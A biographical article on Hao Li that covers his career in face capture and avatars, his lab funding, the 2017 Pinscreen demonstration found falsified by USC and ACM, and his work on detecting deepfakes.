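# Hao Li: from face-tracking research at ETH Zurich to Pinscreen and MBZUAI

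## Li's posts and honors, from Karlsruhe to Abu Dhabi

Hao Li, born in Saarbrücken in 1981, is a German computer scientist who makes moving 3D digital copies of people's faces, hair, bodies and clothes. His field lies between computer graphics, which produces images from 3D models, and computer vision, which recovers shape and movement from photographs and video. Much of his work is performance capture, which means recording an actor's movements or facial expressions to animate a digital character. An avatar is a 3D digital figure that represents a particular person and that software can animate. A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI has replaced or altered a person's face, voice or behavior. Software that makes a digital face follow a live one does most of what is needed to put one person's expressions on someone else's face. Li has worked on both, and on detecting deepfakes.

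Li is a professor and dean at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. He also runs Pinscreen, a Los Angeles avatar company he co-founded in 2015. Its 2017 demonstration led to misconduct findings.

### Posts up to 2022

Li's 2022 CV is the most precise record of his career and gives the month of nearly every move. He wrote it to present himself well, but the table below follows its dates where the short biographies that accompany his talks disagree.

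| Dates | Institution | Post or degree |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Jan 2006 | University of Karlsruhe, Germany | Master's degree in computer science |
| Jul 2006 – Nov 2010 | ETH Zurich, Switzerland | Doctorate under Mark Pauly; research assistant |
| Feb 2010 – Apr 2011 | EPFL, Lausanne, Switzerland | Visiting, then postdoctoral, researcher |
| Apr 2011 – Mar 2012 | Columbia and Princeton, US | Postdoctoral fellow at Columbia, visiting postdoctoral researcher at Princeton |
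| Apr 2012 – Jul 2013 | Industrial Light & Magic (Lucasfilm's effects studio) | Research lead |
| Aug 2013 – May 2019 | University of Southern California (USC) | Assistant professor |
| Jun – Aug 2014 | Weta Digital (effects studio, New Zealand) | Visiting professor |
| Oct 2015 – | Pinscreen | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Aug 2016 – Jun 2020 | USC Institute for Creative Technologies | Director of the Vision and Graphics Lab |
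| May 2019 – Jun 2020 | USC | Associate professor with tenure |
| Nov 2020 – May 2022 | University of California, Berkeley | Distinguished Fellow, Computer Vision Group |
| May 2022 – | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | Associate professor with tenure |

The table omits some shorter stays, including a half-year in Singapore in 2006, a summer at Stanford in 2008 and an internship at Industrial Light & Magic in 2009, three years before the studio hired him. His master's thesis was already about scanning, specifically reconstructing colored objects by projecting patterns of light onto them. His doctoral thesis, *Animation Reconstruction of Deformable Surfaces*, addressed the harder problem of reconstructing surfaces that change shape during scanning, as faces do.

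Li held tenure at USC for thirteen months. Both of his USC posts ended in June 2020, and his CV lists no reason. Throughout his career, he has also consulted for Disney Research, Facebook's headset maker Oculus, Huawei, a maker of radiation therapy equipment, several law firms and, in March 2021, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

### The USC lab and who paid for it

Li directed the Vision and Graphics Lab at the Institute for Creative Technologies (USC ICT), a USC research center funded largely by the US Army. Several biographies instead call him a former director of the whole institute, including MBZUAI's faculty profile *Hao Li*, the World Economic Forum's page of the same name, and a biography from SIGGRAPH Asia, the Asian edition of the main computer graphics conference. The mistake may well come from Li, since the biographical paragraph at the head of his CV has the same wording.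 But the dated list of posts a page later gives his title as "Director of the Vision and Graphics Lab". The institute's own page, *Hao Li*, gives the same title, which settles the matter because the institute would know who its director was. CERN's *Li, Hao*, a speaker biography from his Berkeley period, also gets this right.

The lab's signature equipment was the Light Stage, a sphere of lights and cameras around a seated person. The cameras photograph the face under many patterns of light within seconds. Software compares the photographs to work out the shape of the skin, down to fine wrinkles and pores, and how each patch of it reflects light. An artist can then place the digital face in any scene and light it to match. The scans also serve as training examples for neural networks that infer the same detail from an ordinary photograph, a problem Li's group published on in 2018.

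Li lists sixteen people who worked under him at the lab over the four years, including six research programmers, two digital artists and two project managers.

He puts the research money awarded to him over his career at $18,567,472. Of this, $14.2 million went to USC ICT, $3.5 million to his work elsewhere at USC, and $840,000 was start-up funding from MBZUAI. Adding up the individual ICT entries gives this division:

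| Source of the USC ICT money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| US Army | $8.6 million |
| Other US government | $1.0 million |
| Companies | $4.0 million |
| USC Shoah Foundation | $0.6 million |

Three large Army Research Office awards make up most of the Army's share. The largest, $2.8 million, was for digitizing avatars and "immersive communication" with deep learning. Another $2.6 million was for generating 3D shapes and motion with AI, and $1.4 million was for the capture and display of virtual humans. The smaller Army projects, on lifelike faces for simulated crowds, better-looking virtual soldiers, and camouflage, are more recognizably military. The sponsor of a one-year, $1 million contract titled "Lifelike Digital Human Replica" is given only as "U.S. Government".

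The largest company contract, $1.08 million, came from SOOVII Digital Media Technology. The Japanese printing firm Toppan paid about $700,000, the Japanese film company Toei $580,000 and the games publisher Electronic Arts $460,000. Sony separately funded research on processing Light Stage data. The Shoah Foundation's money went to *New Dimensions in Testimony*, a project that records Holocaust survivors so that visitors can ask their digital likenesses questions.

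Li counts each grant at the full amount awarded, so these sums do not show how much his lab spent under him. Several grants were due to run past his departure, including the $2.6 million one, which was due to run until October 2021. A few others began before he became director.

### Abu Dhabi and the undergraduate program

MBZUAI hired Li in May 2022 and gave him a new laboratory for research on the metaverse, the idea of shared virtual worlds that people enter as avatars. In the university's announcement, *Say hello to virtual human Hao Li* (2022), Li said he hoped to build digital stand-ins that could meet a colleague or a doctor on another continent. He thought a virtual copy of himself would teach better than he does because it would never tire and would know every student's name.

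The lab has since become the Metaverse Center, and Li still directs it. The university promoted him to full professor in 2024, though his biography for that year's SIGGRAPH Asia conference still gives his earlier rank. Early in 2025 he became founding dean of the Undergraduate Division. In August 2026 he held all three posts and was still chief executive of Pinscreen.

The deanship came with a new degree. MBZUAI, which had taught only postgraduates since it opened in 2020, announced a four-year Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 (MBZUAI, 2025). It has an engineering stream about developing and deploying models and a business stream about entrepreneurship and bringing AI into companies. MBZUAI's program page, *World innovation*, lists 28 courses, about five a semester for three years, beginning with Python programming, mathematics, machine learning and communication.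 In the fourth year, students take no classes and earn credit by working full time for a company or building their own start-up. Tuition is $45,000 a year, but the university reports that every current student has a scholarship.

Li explained the thinking behind this in an interview for the Khaleej Times article *UAE: Learn AI from industry leaders* (2025). He and his colleagues had consulted outside experts about what an education should contain when AI can write code. "Do students really need to learn compilers or discrete mathematics in depth?" he asked. His complaint about existing AI degrees was that universities bolt them onto a computer science course, so that mathematicians teach calculus without any reference to AI. The Abu Dhabi program was to start from AI instead, and to teach business alongside it from the first semester. He wanted people who had sold companies to teach entrepreneurship,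 and first-year students were to pitch to real investors. He also wanted philosophy, ethics and communication in the curriculum. (Discrete mathematics has not gone away entirely: it is among the topics of the entrance exam.)

It is hard to tell how much of the program's design is Li's own. He says "we" throughout that interview. In its launch statement, the university quoted its president, Eric Xing, and its board chairman, but did not mention Li. He is plainly the program's head and chief public advocate, and by his own account he was one of several people who designed it.

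Classes began on August 18, 2025. Nasir (2025), in *Inside Abu Dhabi's elite AI undergraduate programme*, reported more than 2,000 applications and an acceptance rate of about 5 percent. In March, MBZUAI had planned to admit at most 100 students, but 115 started. They came from more than 25 countries, and over a quarter were Emirati, according to MBZUAI's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes 400+ students* (2025). A second class of more than 140 followed in August 2026, according to a Chinese newswire item, *阿布扎比人工智能大学开启新学年* (2026). Nobody will graduate before 2029, so there is no evidence yet on whether Li's bet about compilers was good.

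### Honors

| Year | Honor | Awarding body | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Best paper | Symposium on Computer Animation | *Face/Off*, on live facial puppetry, with Thibaut Weise, Luc Van Gool and Mark Pauly |
| 2013 | 35 Innovators Under 35 | MIT Technology Review | Matching 3D scans of changing shapes, digitizing people and capturing facial performances live |
| 2015 | Faculty Research Award | Google | $52,000 for a project on digitizing face and hair together |
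| 2015 | Research Grant | Okawa Foundation | $10,000 in research support |
| 2015 | Andrew and Erna Viterbi Early Career Chair | USC | A named chair, held while he was an assistant professor |
| 2018 | Young Investigator award | US Office of Naval Research | About $592,000 over three years for digitizing whole people and capturing performances outside the studio |
| 2019 | Membership of the Information Science and Technology study group | DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Advising on technologies for national security |
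| 2020 | Best in Show, Real-Time Live! | SIGGRAPH | "Volumetric human teleportation" |
| 2025 | Membership | Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences | By invitation, as one of 534 people that year |

Biographies of Li list several different kinds of recognition as "awards". The Google, Okawa and Navy entries are funding for future research. The DARPA entry is an appointment to an advisory group that MBZUAI describes as 30 leading US computer scientists from universities and companies. Only the 2009 and 2020 prizes honor specific finished work, and Li shared both.

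The 2020 prize came from Real-Time Live!, the part of the SIGGRAPH conference where teams must run their systems in front of an audience. The winning system reconstructed a person's whole clothed body in 3D from a single webcam and streamed the moving result live. SIGGRAPH's *Hao Li* credits the award to a team that also included Kyle Olszewski, Yuliang Xiu, Shunsuke Saito and Zeng Huang.

MBZUAI dated the Google, Okawa and Viterbi awards to 2013 in its 2022 announcement. But Li dates all three to 2015, as does MBZUAI in its current profile of him, and his grant list shows that the Google money arrived in February 2015.

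His CV also lists less important distinctions. In 2016 Microsoft Academic, a search engine for research papers, ranked him first in computer graphics for the preceding five years, which gives some indication of how much other researchers were using his work. The CV also cites a website's list of the best Los Angeles start-ups of 2021, which is less significant.

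## Tracking faces live, at ETH Zurich and in film studios

When Li began his doctorate in 2006, film studios usually captured a face by sticking dots on it. Software can easily follow the dots because each one stays on the same spot of skin, but a face has room for only so many, and the skin between them goes unrecorded. By then, scanners had become fast enough to measure hundreds of thousands of points on a bare face 30 times a second. But a scanner records only the side of a surface that faces it, and its data doesn't show which points in successive scans belong to the same spot of skin.

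In *Animation Reconstruction of Deformable Surfaces*, Li (2010) tried to fill both gaps by combining scans taken at different times. When a hand closes, the palm disappears from view, but earlier scans have already captured its shape. Li doubted that better scanners would ever solve this problem, because a moving body always hides parts of itself. To combine two scans, software must first bend one until it lines up with the other, a step called non-rigid registration, which is the central technique of the thesis.

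### Bending one scan onto another

The task is circular. To bend a scan correctly, the software needs to know which points match, and it can only find the matches reliably once it has bent the scan. Li's method therefore alternates between the two:

1. Spread a few hundred nodes over the first scan. Each node can shift, turn and stretch the surface around it, and points between nodes follow a blend of the nearest ones.
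2. Pair each sample point with the closest point on the second scan. Throw out pairs that are far apart, that face different ways, or that lie on the edge of the second scan, where the surface may simply have gone out of view.
3. Adjust all the nodes together to make one number, the energy E, as small as possible.
4. Find the closest points again and repeat. When E stops improving, halve the penalties for bending and carry on.

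The energy has three parts:

E = F + a·R + b·S

F measures how far the bent surface still is from the second scan. It mostly counts distance perpendicular to the surface, so points can slide along the surface to a better match. R penalizes unnatural distortion. It is zero if a node only shifts and rotates, and grows if the node stretches or shears the surface. S penalizes unevenness by comparing where one node's movement would carry its neighbor with where the neighbor actually goes.

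The weights a and b set the stiffness. Suppose a node stretches the surface by 10 percent in one direction. The squared length is then 1.21, and R is the square of its difference from 1, or 0.044. Li starts with a at 1,000, so the stretch adds a penalty of 44, and the scan moves almost like a solid object. After fourteen halvings, a is below 0.1 and the same stretch adds almost no penalty. By then the big movements are in place, and the surface can loosen to follow a cheek or a lip.

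Li had published an earlier version of the method with Robert Sumner and Mark Pauly in 2008. He tested that version against two existing methods on scans of a person's head and torso. With scans twelve frames apart, one of the existing methods brought the surfaces closer together than Li's did, but it laid the upper lip over the lower one, while Li's matched the lips correctly. At twenty frames apart, all three methods failed because the scans had too little surface in common. The slowest of Li's examples took 2 minutes 19 seconds for one pair of scans. The nodes were also too sparse to capture wrinkles, which needed a separate pass.

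The technique also has a medical use. Li consulted for C-RAD, which makes radiation therapy equipment, and in 2014 he co-authored a paper on tracking tumors with a depth sensor during treatment. Li himself claims that his algorithms have improved treatment "all over the world."

### *Face/Off*: a live puppet

Registration this slow can't keep up with a live performance, so Weise, Li and colleagues (2009) did the slow work beforehand in *Face/Off*. Their scanner projected striped patterns onto the actor's face and calculated its shape from how the stripes bent, 25 times a second and without markers.

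The actor first held a neutral expression while turning their head in front of the scanner. The software merged about 200 scans into one model, an operator marked 24 reference points by hand, and the software warped a generic face mesh of 25,000 points to fit. That took about five minutes. In another five, the actor performed 26 short sequences, including the basic emotions with the mouth open and closed, blowing, and a long spoken sentence. The software then registered the mesh to each of the roughly 2,000 scans from these sequences, with extra routines for the lips, chin and eyelids, since a blink may last only one frame. At ten seconds a scan, this comes to about five and a half hours.

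From these recordings the team took 200 face shapes and applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding the main patterns of variation in data. The software could then represent any expression as the actor's average face plus varying amounts of 32 patterns, which covered more than 98 percent of the variation in the recordings. During the live performance it only had to find 32 numbers per frame instead of 75,000 coordinates. It ran at 15 frames a second on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

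Transferring expressions to another face also required preparation. For each recorded expression, the software calculated how every triangle of the actor's mesh had turned and stretched, then applied the same changes to the target face. This took half an hour, needed only one still 3D model of the target, and produced a second set of 32 patterns controlled by the same 32 numbers. The team made a laser-scanned statue of Julius Caesar smile and talk, and let one actor control another's face. Making one person's face copy another's expressions is called facial reenactment, though here it was done on a 3D model and not yet in a video.

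In a 200-frame test of a speaking actor, the typical error was below half a millimeter, and the largest error in a frame was usually 2 to 4 millimeters. But Weise and colleagues measured these errors against the scanner's own noisy data, and a close fit does not prove that the right points match, as the swapped lips in Li's thesis show. The system did not track the eyes or reproduce the tongue, teeth or moving hair. If the actor made a face that was not in the recordings, the result was plausible but often wrong.

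### Blendshapes and a cheap camera

The 32 patterns suit a computer better than an animator, because none of them means "smile". Animators prefer blendshapes, a set of sculpted expressions of one face that they mix in varying amounts. If b₀ is the neutral face and b₁, b₂ and so on are the sculpted expressions, the mixed face v is:

v = b₀ + x₁(b₁ − b₀) + x₂(b₂ − b₀) + …

Each weight x runs from 0, for none of that expression, to 1, for all of it. Take one corner of the mouth, measured in millimeters from the center of the lips. Say it rests 25 across and 0 up. In the sculpted smile it sits at 31 across and 8 up, a change of +6 and +8. In the sculpted open mouth it sits at 23 across and 10 down, a change of −2 and −10. For half a smile with the mouth 30 percent open:

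- Across: 25 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × (−2) = 27.4
- Up: 0 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × (−10) = 1

Doing the same sum for every point gives the whole face. Expressions are also easy to transfer to another character. If a monkey has its own sculpted smile and open mouth, the same weights, 0.5 and 0.3, will give it the matching expression, however different its face is.

In *Realtime performance-based facial animation* (2011), Weise, Bouaziz and colleagues combined blendshapes with Microsoft's Kinect, a depth camera that anyone could buy as a games accessory (Weise, Bouaziz and colleagues, *Kinect-based Facial Animation*, conference talk). For each frame, the software estimated the position of the head and a set of blendshape weights (Pauly, *Real-time Performance-Based Facial Animation*, 2012).

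The Kinect's measurements were too noisy for ordinary tracking, so the team added a database of existing facial animations. The software looked for weights that fitted the camera's data and also resembled the way faces moved in the database, so a noisy frame could no longer produce an impossible expression. This biased the results towards expressions already in the database. Two years later, Li himself complained that the results were believable but missed what was particular to the actor, especially around the mouth and eyes.

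### Faceshift, Animoji and who deserves the credit

A variant of this technology became Faceshift, facial animation software sold by a company of the same name. Apple bought the company in 2015 and two years later released the iPhone X with Animoji, cartoon heads that copy the user's expressions using the phone's front depth camera.

"My research has led to the Animoji technology in Apple's iPhone X," Li writes in his CV. He was certainly one of the people whose research led to it, but he doesn't mention the others in that sentence. Thibaut Weise was first author of both the 2009 and 2011 papers, and Pauly, Li's supervisor, was last author. In his thesis, Li thanks Weise for "your awesome 3D scanner". Sumner and others had earlier developed the methods for bending a mesh with nodes and for copying its triangles' movements onto another face.

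Li's own share is still substantial. Pauly's outline cites a 2009 paper with Li as first author for the step that fits a generic face to the user's scan. Li also led the 2010 work on building a full set of personal blendshapes from a few example expressions, which the 2011 system used. After he left, Bouaziz, Wang and Pauly developed another real-time tracker at EPFL without him. Apple therefore bought a line of research that had continued for some years after Li's part in it ended.

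There is no sign that Li worked for Faceshift. His CV doesn't list it under posts or consulting, though it does include consulting jobs that lasted a single month. There is also no evidence that he held shares or patent rights, though he could have held them without listing them. He moved to the United States in April 2011, before the Kinect paper came out.

### Film work: Industrial Light & Magic and Weta Digital

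The system Li had helped to build needed at least seven example expressions from each new user, about five minutes of preparation and some manual correction. At Industrial Light & Magic, Li, Yu and colleagues presented a competing system in *Realtime Facial Animation with On-the-fly Correctives* (2013). It needed only one scan of the actor's neutral face to start, and learned the actor's other expressions during the performance.

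The software started with 23 generic expressions, adapted automatically to the actor's face. In each frame, it found the best blendshape weights using the depth image and 40 points around the eyes, eyebrows and lips that a commercial program located in the video. It then deformed the resulting mesh to fit the camera's data. The difference between the meshes before and after this step captured what the 23 expressions could not reproduce, such as a crooked smile. The software collected 200 of these differences and extracted seven "corrective" shapes from them, which it updated as new expressions came in. The original 23 stayed fixed so that a run of bad data could not gradually make the model look less like a human face.

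Together, the stages take a little over 20 milliseconds a frame on a 2012 laptop, fast enough for live use. In a side-by-side comparison, the new system followed the actors' lips and emotions more closely than the 2011 system. The team also plotted an error that dropped quickly whenever the actor made a new expression. This error is the distance between the learned model and the system's own final output, so the plot shows that the software learned what it was tracking but doesn't show whether the tracking was accurate.

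Much of the improvement also did not reach the digital character, because Li and colleagues transferred only the blendshape weights. The fine detail in the corrective shapes stayed in the actor's own model. Better tracking still improved the weights, which made the characters more expressive.

Studio artists made the characters, and the team thanks Gio Nakpil and Michael Koperwas for a gargoyle, Hieu Phan for a baby and Hiroki Itokazu for a monkey. The team intended the software mainly for previews, in which a director can plan a shot or an actor can practice with a digital body. According to SIGGRAPH's biography of Li, he developed real-time capture technology at the studio for *Star Wars: Episode VII*. He left his staff post there more than two years before that film opened, and his screen credit from the studio is for *Noah* (2014).

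Li's best-known film job was at Weta Digital. The actor Paul Walker died in November 2013, partway through the filming of *Furious 7*. His brothers stood in for him in the remaining scenes, and Weta replaced their faces with a digital version of his. Li spent the summer of 2014 at Weta, where he worked on the facial capture system for the digital Walker. He also worked on digitizing hair, and has a credit on that year's *Hobbit* film.

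A capture system supplies only the movement of a face, so Weta's artists still had to build a likeness of Walker, correct its expressions, light it to match each scene and blend it into the footage. Li says he "worked on the digital reenactment", which is accurate and doesn't overstate his role. It is unknown how much of what audiences saw depended on his software.

### A headset that reads its wearer's face

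Virtual reality headsets posed a new problem for face tracking because they cover the eyes and eyebrows, which a camera needs to see. Li worked on this problem with Oculus while consulting there from August 2014 to July 2015. Facebook and Oculus gave his USC group two awards of $25,000 in 2015.

Li and seven co-authors presented the prototype at SIGGRAPH that August. Thin strain sensors in the headset's foam lining detected how the skin pressed and stretched around the eyes and forehead, while a depth camera on an arm in front of the headset recorded the mouth. The software combined both signals to animate the wearer's avatar live. Each wearer had to train the system once and recalibrate it briefly every time they put the headset on, because the foam's position shifted slightly between uses.

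## The 2017 Pinscreen avatar demonstration and the misconduct findings

Li's earlier systems needed a depth camera or sensors, and usually some preparation for each new user. With Pinscreen, which he co-founded in October 2015, he set out to replace the special equipment and preparation with one ordinary photograph. In a 2016 conference abstract, *Pinscreen*, the developers promised a realistic 3D head with hair that anyone could animate immediately using a normal camera. They intended it for personalized games, social networks in virtual reality and video messengers that swap faces.

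Pinscreen launched publicly in November 2016, in the week of the US presidential election, with software that distorted faces into caricatures. USC ICT's *Pinscreen Launches with High-Tech Distractions for a Nerve-Wracking Election* (2016) presented the start-up as giving mainstream users what only studios such as Industrial Light & Magic and Weta had. By June 2018 the company had raised $3.8 million in venture funding from backers including Softbank Ventures Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times. Li was running the company and his USC lab at the same time.

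### From one photograph to an animated head

The main description of the system is *Avatar digitization from a single image for real-time rendering* by Hu, Saito and colleagues (2017), with Li as the last of ten authors. They claimed the system was fully automatic, worked on everyday photographs, and produced heads that looked about as good as game characters made by professional artists. In vfxblog's *SIGGRAPH Asia tech papers preview* (2017), Li called it the first system to build a complete game-style avatar, with hair and all its animation controls, from a single picture.

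A publisher's investigation later found falsified data in this paper, so the steps below are what the developers claim their system does. Most of the detail comes from Pinscreen's patent of the same title (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020).

1. The software separates the face from the hair in the photograph.
2. It fits a 3D face to the picture by estimating the shape of the face and the direction it is pointing.
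3. It works out the color of the skin without the shadows and highlights, and invents the fine detail that the photograph doesn't show.
4. It adds eyes, teeth, tongue and gums, and sets up blendshapes and joints so that the head can move.
5. A neural network classifies the hairstyle. The software then searches a database for the most similar 3D hairstyle of that type.
6. It bends this hairstyle to fit the photograph, corrects collisions and covers any bald spots.
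7. It colors and textures the hair and joins it to the face.

The third step is necessary because a photograph rarely shows the whole face, and the parts it does show often have too little detail. The software computes a set of numbers that record which small visual patterns tend to occur together in the visible skin. It then looks for a blend of faces in its database whose skin, over the same area, gives nearly the same numbers. It uses the same blend of their complete faces to estimate how the hidden skin should look.

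Suppose one of these numbers measures freckles, and the visible half of someone's face scores 0.30. Over the same half, face A in the database scores 0.20 and face B scores 0.60. A blend of 75 percent A and 25 percent B matches, since 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30. If A scores 0.24 over the whole face and B scores 0.56, the same blend gives a whole-face target of 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.32. The real system has to match many such numbers at once. The result is an informed guess, and Li and colleagues concede in the patent that it may not literally match the person's skin, though they call it "a very convincing facsimile."

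Hair is harder because it has volume, varies widely and is mostly hidden in any one picture. Film studios model it strand by strand, which is too slow for a game. Pinscreen used polystrips, flat ribbons that each represent many strands. An image on each ribbon makes it look like hair, and a mask makes parts of it transparent so that the edges look wispy. Games already used such ribbons, but skilled artists had to arrange them by hand. Li told vfxblog that the idea was to customize existing ribbon hairstyles for each person automatically.

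The method therefore allows some handwork, since artists could make the hairstyles in the database in advance. But a "fully automatic" system can't have an artist working on the avatar of the particular person in the photograph. The patent does not establish whether Pinscreen's software could work without such an artist in 2017, because Pinscreen filed this application in August 2018, a year after the demonstration, and patent examiners do not normally run an applicant's software.

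### What the audience saw on August 1, 2017

Pinscreen presented its system at SIGGRAPH's Real-Time Live! show. Li told the audience they would see how to build "a high-quality 3D avatar from a single image" and animate it with a webcam. Iman Sadeghi, the company's vice president of engineering, then photographed himself with a webcam. A few seconds later, a 3D model of his head appeared on the screen, moving and changing its expression. He clicked on photographs of other people, and models of their heads appeared too, apparently generated on the spot. This account comes from Retraction Watch, a news site that covers withdrawn papers and research misconduct.

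The team also put an avatar into a game scene, where it responded to changes in the lighting, and overlaid avatars on the faces of people in a video call. Three days later, the University of California, San Diego, where Sadeghi had earned his doctorate, celebrated the event. Its article *CSE Alumnus Demonstrates Rapid but Realistic 3D Avatar Creation* (2017) described software that turned a selfie into an avatar "in a matter of seconds." The university may have heard this from Sadeghi, but the demonstration evidently gave the same impression. The accompanying short paper, *Pinscreen* by Li, Saito and colleagues (2017), was subtitled "creating performance-driven avatars in seconds."

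USC later opened an investigation, and its committee had a consultant review the code that Sadeghi used on stage. The consultant found that Pinscreen had built every avatar in the demonstration beforehand. The software would have shown Sadeghi's head whatever the webcam captured.

It is unclear how fast Pinscreen's real system was that August. In November 2017 Li told vfxblog that the main paper showed a prototype from half a year earlier, for which the computation was "quite involved." He said Pinscreen's latest prototype took only several seconds, but did not say when it had started working.

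### Sadeghi's lawsuit and Li's first denial

Sadeghi had left Google for Pinscreen and stayed about six months. Li fired him in August 2017, the month of the demonstration. On June 11, 2018, Sadeghi sued the company. The Los Angeles Times reported his main allegations and interviewed Li, who denied all of them:

| Sadeghi's allegation | Li's reply in June 2018 |
|---|---|
| Pinscreen did not have the know-how to produce the technology it had promised | The company's app proves that the technology works |
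| Engineers made images by hand that should have come from automatic software, particularly for a paper submitted to SIGGRAPH | "All the allegations are 100% false" |
| Li fired him after he raised this problem and unpaid overtime | Li fired him for being "unproductive"; he was a "disgruntled employee" |

The working app does little to answer the first two allegations, because it shows what Pinscreen could do by June 2018, and Sadeghi's complaint was about 2017. In November 2017, more than three months after the demonstration, Li was still saying the company was "about to launch" an app with this technology.

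The trade publication fxguide also defended Pinscreen. In August 2018 its article *A.I. at SIGGRAPH* stated that Pinscreen had never fabricated data in its published papers or its Real-Time Live! demonstrations, but offered no evidence and did not mention the lawsuit. fxguide was not a disinterested observer, since Pinscreen had been using the face of fxguide's Mike Seymour for tests.

The same article reported a plan to make an avatar of a volunteer during that month's Real-Time Live! show. In *Pinscreen Avatars in your Pocket*, Nagano, Hu and Goldwhite (2018) proposed doing the same with an audience member at SIGGRAPH Asia. This is a much better test than using an employee's face, because a company can't prepare the avatar of someone it hasn't yet chosen. Even a complete success would be little evidence about the 2017 demonstration, because by the time of these shows Pinscreen had a new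 system, in which a neural network generated the image of the face.

### What USC and ACM found

After suing, Sadeghi took his complaint to USC and to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that runs SIGGRAPH and published both papers. Both organizations investigated and found falsification.

USC's committee concluded that Li "knowingly and intentionally presented a falsified demonstration of his software" to mislead the audience into thinking that the software was making avatars in real time. It found that he and his team had instead shown "pre-programmed, manually produced avatar generation." According to Retraction Watch, USC also found that Li had falsely presented his research in the two papers. Two federal grants, including his Navy award, had funded his research. Retraction Watch did not give a date for USC's report or mention any penalty from the university.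 It noted that Li left USC in 2020, but gave no reason.

Li rejected the accusation. In his responses to USC, he wrote that there was "absolutely NO fabrication and/or falsification" by his teams at USC or Pinscreen, and that nobody associated with him had misled the public or other scientists. He argued that the show's rules allowed teams to preload avatars in case of connectivity problems, and he cited letters from SIGGRAPH organizers that he said supported him.

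That defense plausibly explains why there were finished avatars on the computer, because live demonstrations do fail and a sensible team brings a backup. But a backup is meant for when the live version fails, so it doesn't explain the consultant's finding that the webcam picture could not have changed the result. Preloading also doesn't address USC's finding that people had made the avatars by hand. In the passages that Retraction Watch quoted, Li answered that finding only with his general denial.

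ACM's Ethics and Plagiarism Committee found, in a letter dated September 14, 2022, that the presentation "falsely presented pre-generated images as dynamically created." It wrote that the preloading "should have been disclosed to the audience, but was not," so the audience needed to know even if the organizers had given permission. The committee added that the falsification extended to the main paper, published in *ACM Transactions on Graphics*. In the quoted passage, the committee doesn't specify which of the paper's results were false. That is an important gap, because the paper was not a live demonstration, so the falsification in it must have taken a different form.

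The committee found the authors "guilty" of violating ACM's policy on plagiarism, misrepresentation and falsification, and judged the violation "severe." The policy covers all three, but the quoted findings concern falsification, not plagiarism. The penalties included retraction of both papers and a five-year ban on submitting work to ACM publications or holding any official role in them.

USC's report and ACM's letter are public only because Sadeghi, who is suing Li's company, posted them on his website. Retraction Watch reported on both in January 2023. Scott Delman, ACM's director of publications, told the site that the letter he had signed was "confidential" and "not intended to be made public", in effect confirming that it is real. USC has not confirmed that its report is real. A spokesperson for its engineering school did not respond when Retraction Watch asked about the report, and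 Li did not respond to the site either.

### The whistleblower's own penalty

Sadeghi was an author of both papers and had run the demonstration, so ACM penalized him too. On October 14, 2022, he wrote to ask ACM to reconsider. He pointed out that he had reported the violations, preserved evidence and helped both investigations. He also alleged that Li had used his power as chief executive to force him to take part, that a confidentiality contract had made it harder to report the violations, and that Li had fired him for repeatedly objecting. He argued that it was wrong to hold "the perpetrator and the victim of coercion" equally accountable just because both were listed as authors.

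In the findings that Retraction Watch quoted, neither USC nor ACM decided whether Li had coerced Sadeghi. USC's quoted finding about intent names Li, while ACM's letter refers to the authors as a group. Each paper had ten authors, nine of whom were on both. It is unknown how ACM answered Sadeghi's letter.

Pinscreen applied for its patent less than three months after Sadeghi sued, and did not name him among the seven inventors. The omission may be only weak evidence that he had little to do with designing the method, given that timing and because being an inventor differs from being an author.

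### Where the case stands

The last firm news of the retractions and the lawsuit dates from January 2023, when Retraction Watch expected ACM to retract the papers "soon" and the suit was still going on in Los Angeles Superior Court. It is unclear whether ACM has since published the retraction notices or whether the suit has ended.

SIGGRAPH's online history archive lists the main paper, and *HairCS* (2026), a paper on modeling hair, cites it without marking it as retracted. Neither is good evidence that ACM changed its mind, because researchers often cite retracted papers without noticing the retraction, and a conference's historical archive may list everything its speakers presented.

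The five-year ban will last until September 2027 if it started on the date of the letter and ACM has not shortened it. SIGGRAPH Asia published a biography of Li as a presenter in 2024, during that period. This may not have broken the ban, which reportedly covers ACM's publications but not speaking at its conferences.

MBZUAI hired Li four months before ACM's letter and has since promoted him. Retraction Watch's article included no comment from the university, which has made no known public statement about the findings. It is unknown whether MBZUAI knew about USC's investigation when it hired him.

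## Deepfakes: making them, detecting them and using them in film

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought Li into deepfake detection because he was good at making deepfakes. In early 2019, Matt Turek, who managed the agency's media forensics program, MediFor, asked Li to show his deepfakes to its researchers. According to MIT Technology Review's *The world’s top deepfake artist is wrestling with the monster he created*, this led Li to collaborate with Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley. Li made deepfakes for Farid to catch, then refined them to escape detection.

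### Recognizing people by how they move

Older detectors relied on flaws in the picture that could be fixed or erased. Faces in the first deepfakes hardly ever blinked, because the pictures used to make them rarely showed closed eyes. Soon after researchers published a detector that exploited this, the fakes began to blink. Other detectors relied on faint traces in the pixels, which anyone can destroy by compressing the video again.

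Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, looked at how a person moves instead. Li was the last of the six authors. Someone might habitually blink as they start to smile, or nod as they start to speak, as he explained to Joshua New in *5 Q’s for Hao Li, Associate Professor of Computer Science at USC* (2019). Deepfakes disturb these habits in different ways:

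- A face swap puts a famous face on an impersonator's head, so the movements are the impersonator's.
- In a "puppet-master" fake, which is a form of facial reenactment, a performer controls the famous person's whole face.
- A lip-sync fake changes only the mouth, to match new audio, so the mouth no longer moves in step with the rest of the face.

The method has four steps:

1. Track the face in genuine videos of one person. In each frame, measure 16 facial movements, such as raising the upper lip, along with the head's nod and sideways tilt and the mouth's width and opening. That makes 20 measurements.
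2. Cut the video into 10-second clips. For every pair of measurements, calculate how closely the two rise and fall together during the clip. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.
3. Train a standard classifier, a one-class support vector machine, to draw a boundary around the sets of 190 numbers that are normal for this person.
4. Calculate the same 190 numbers for a suspect clip. If they fall outside the boundary, count it as fake.

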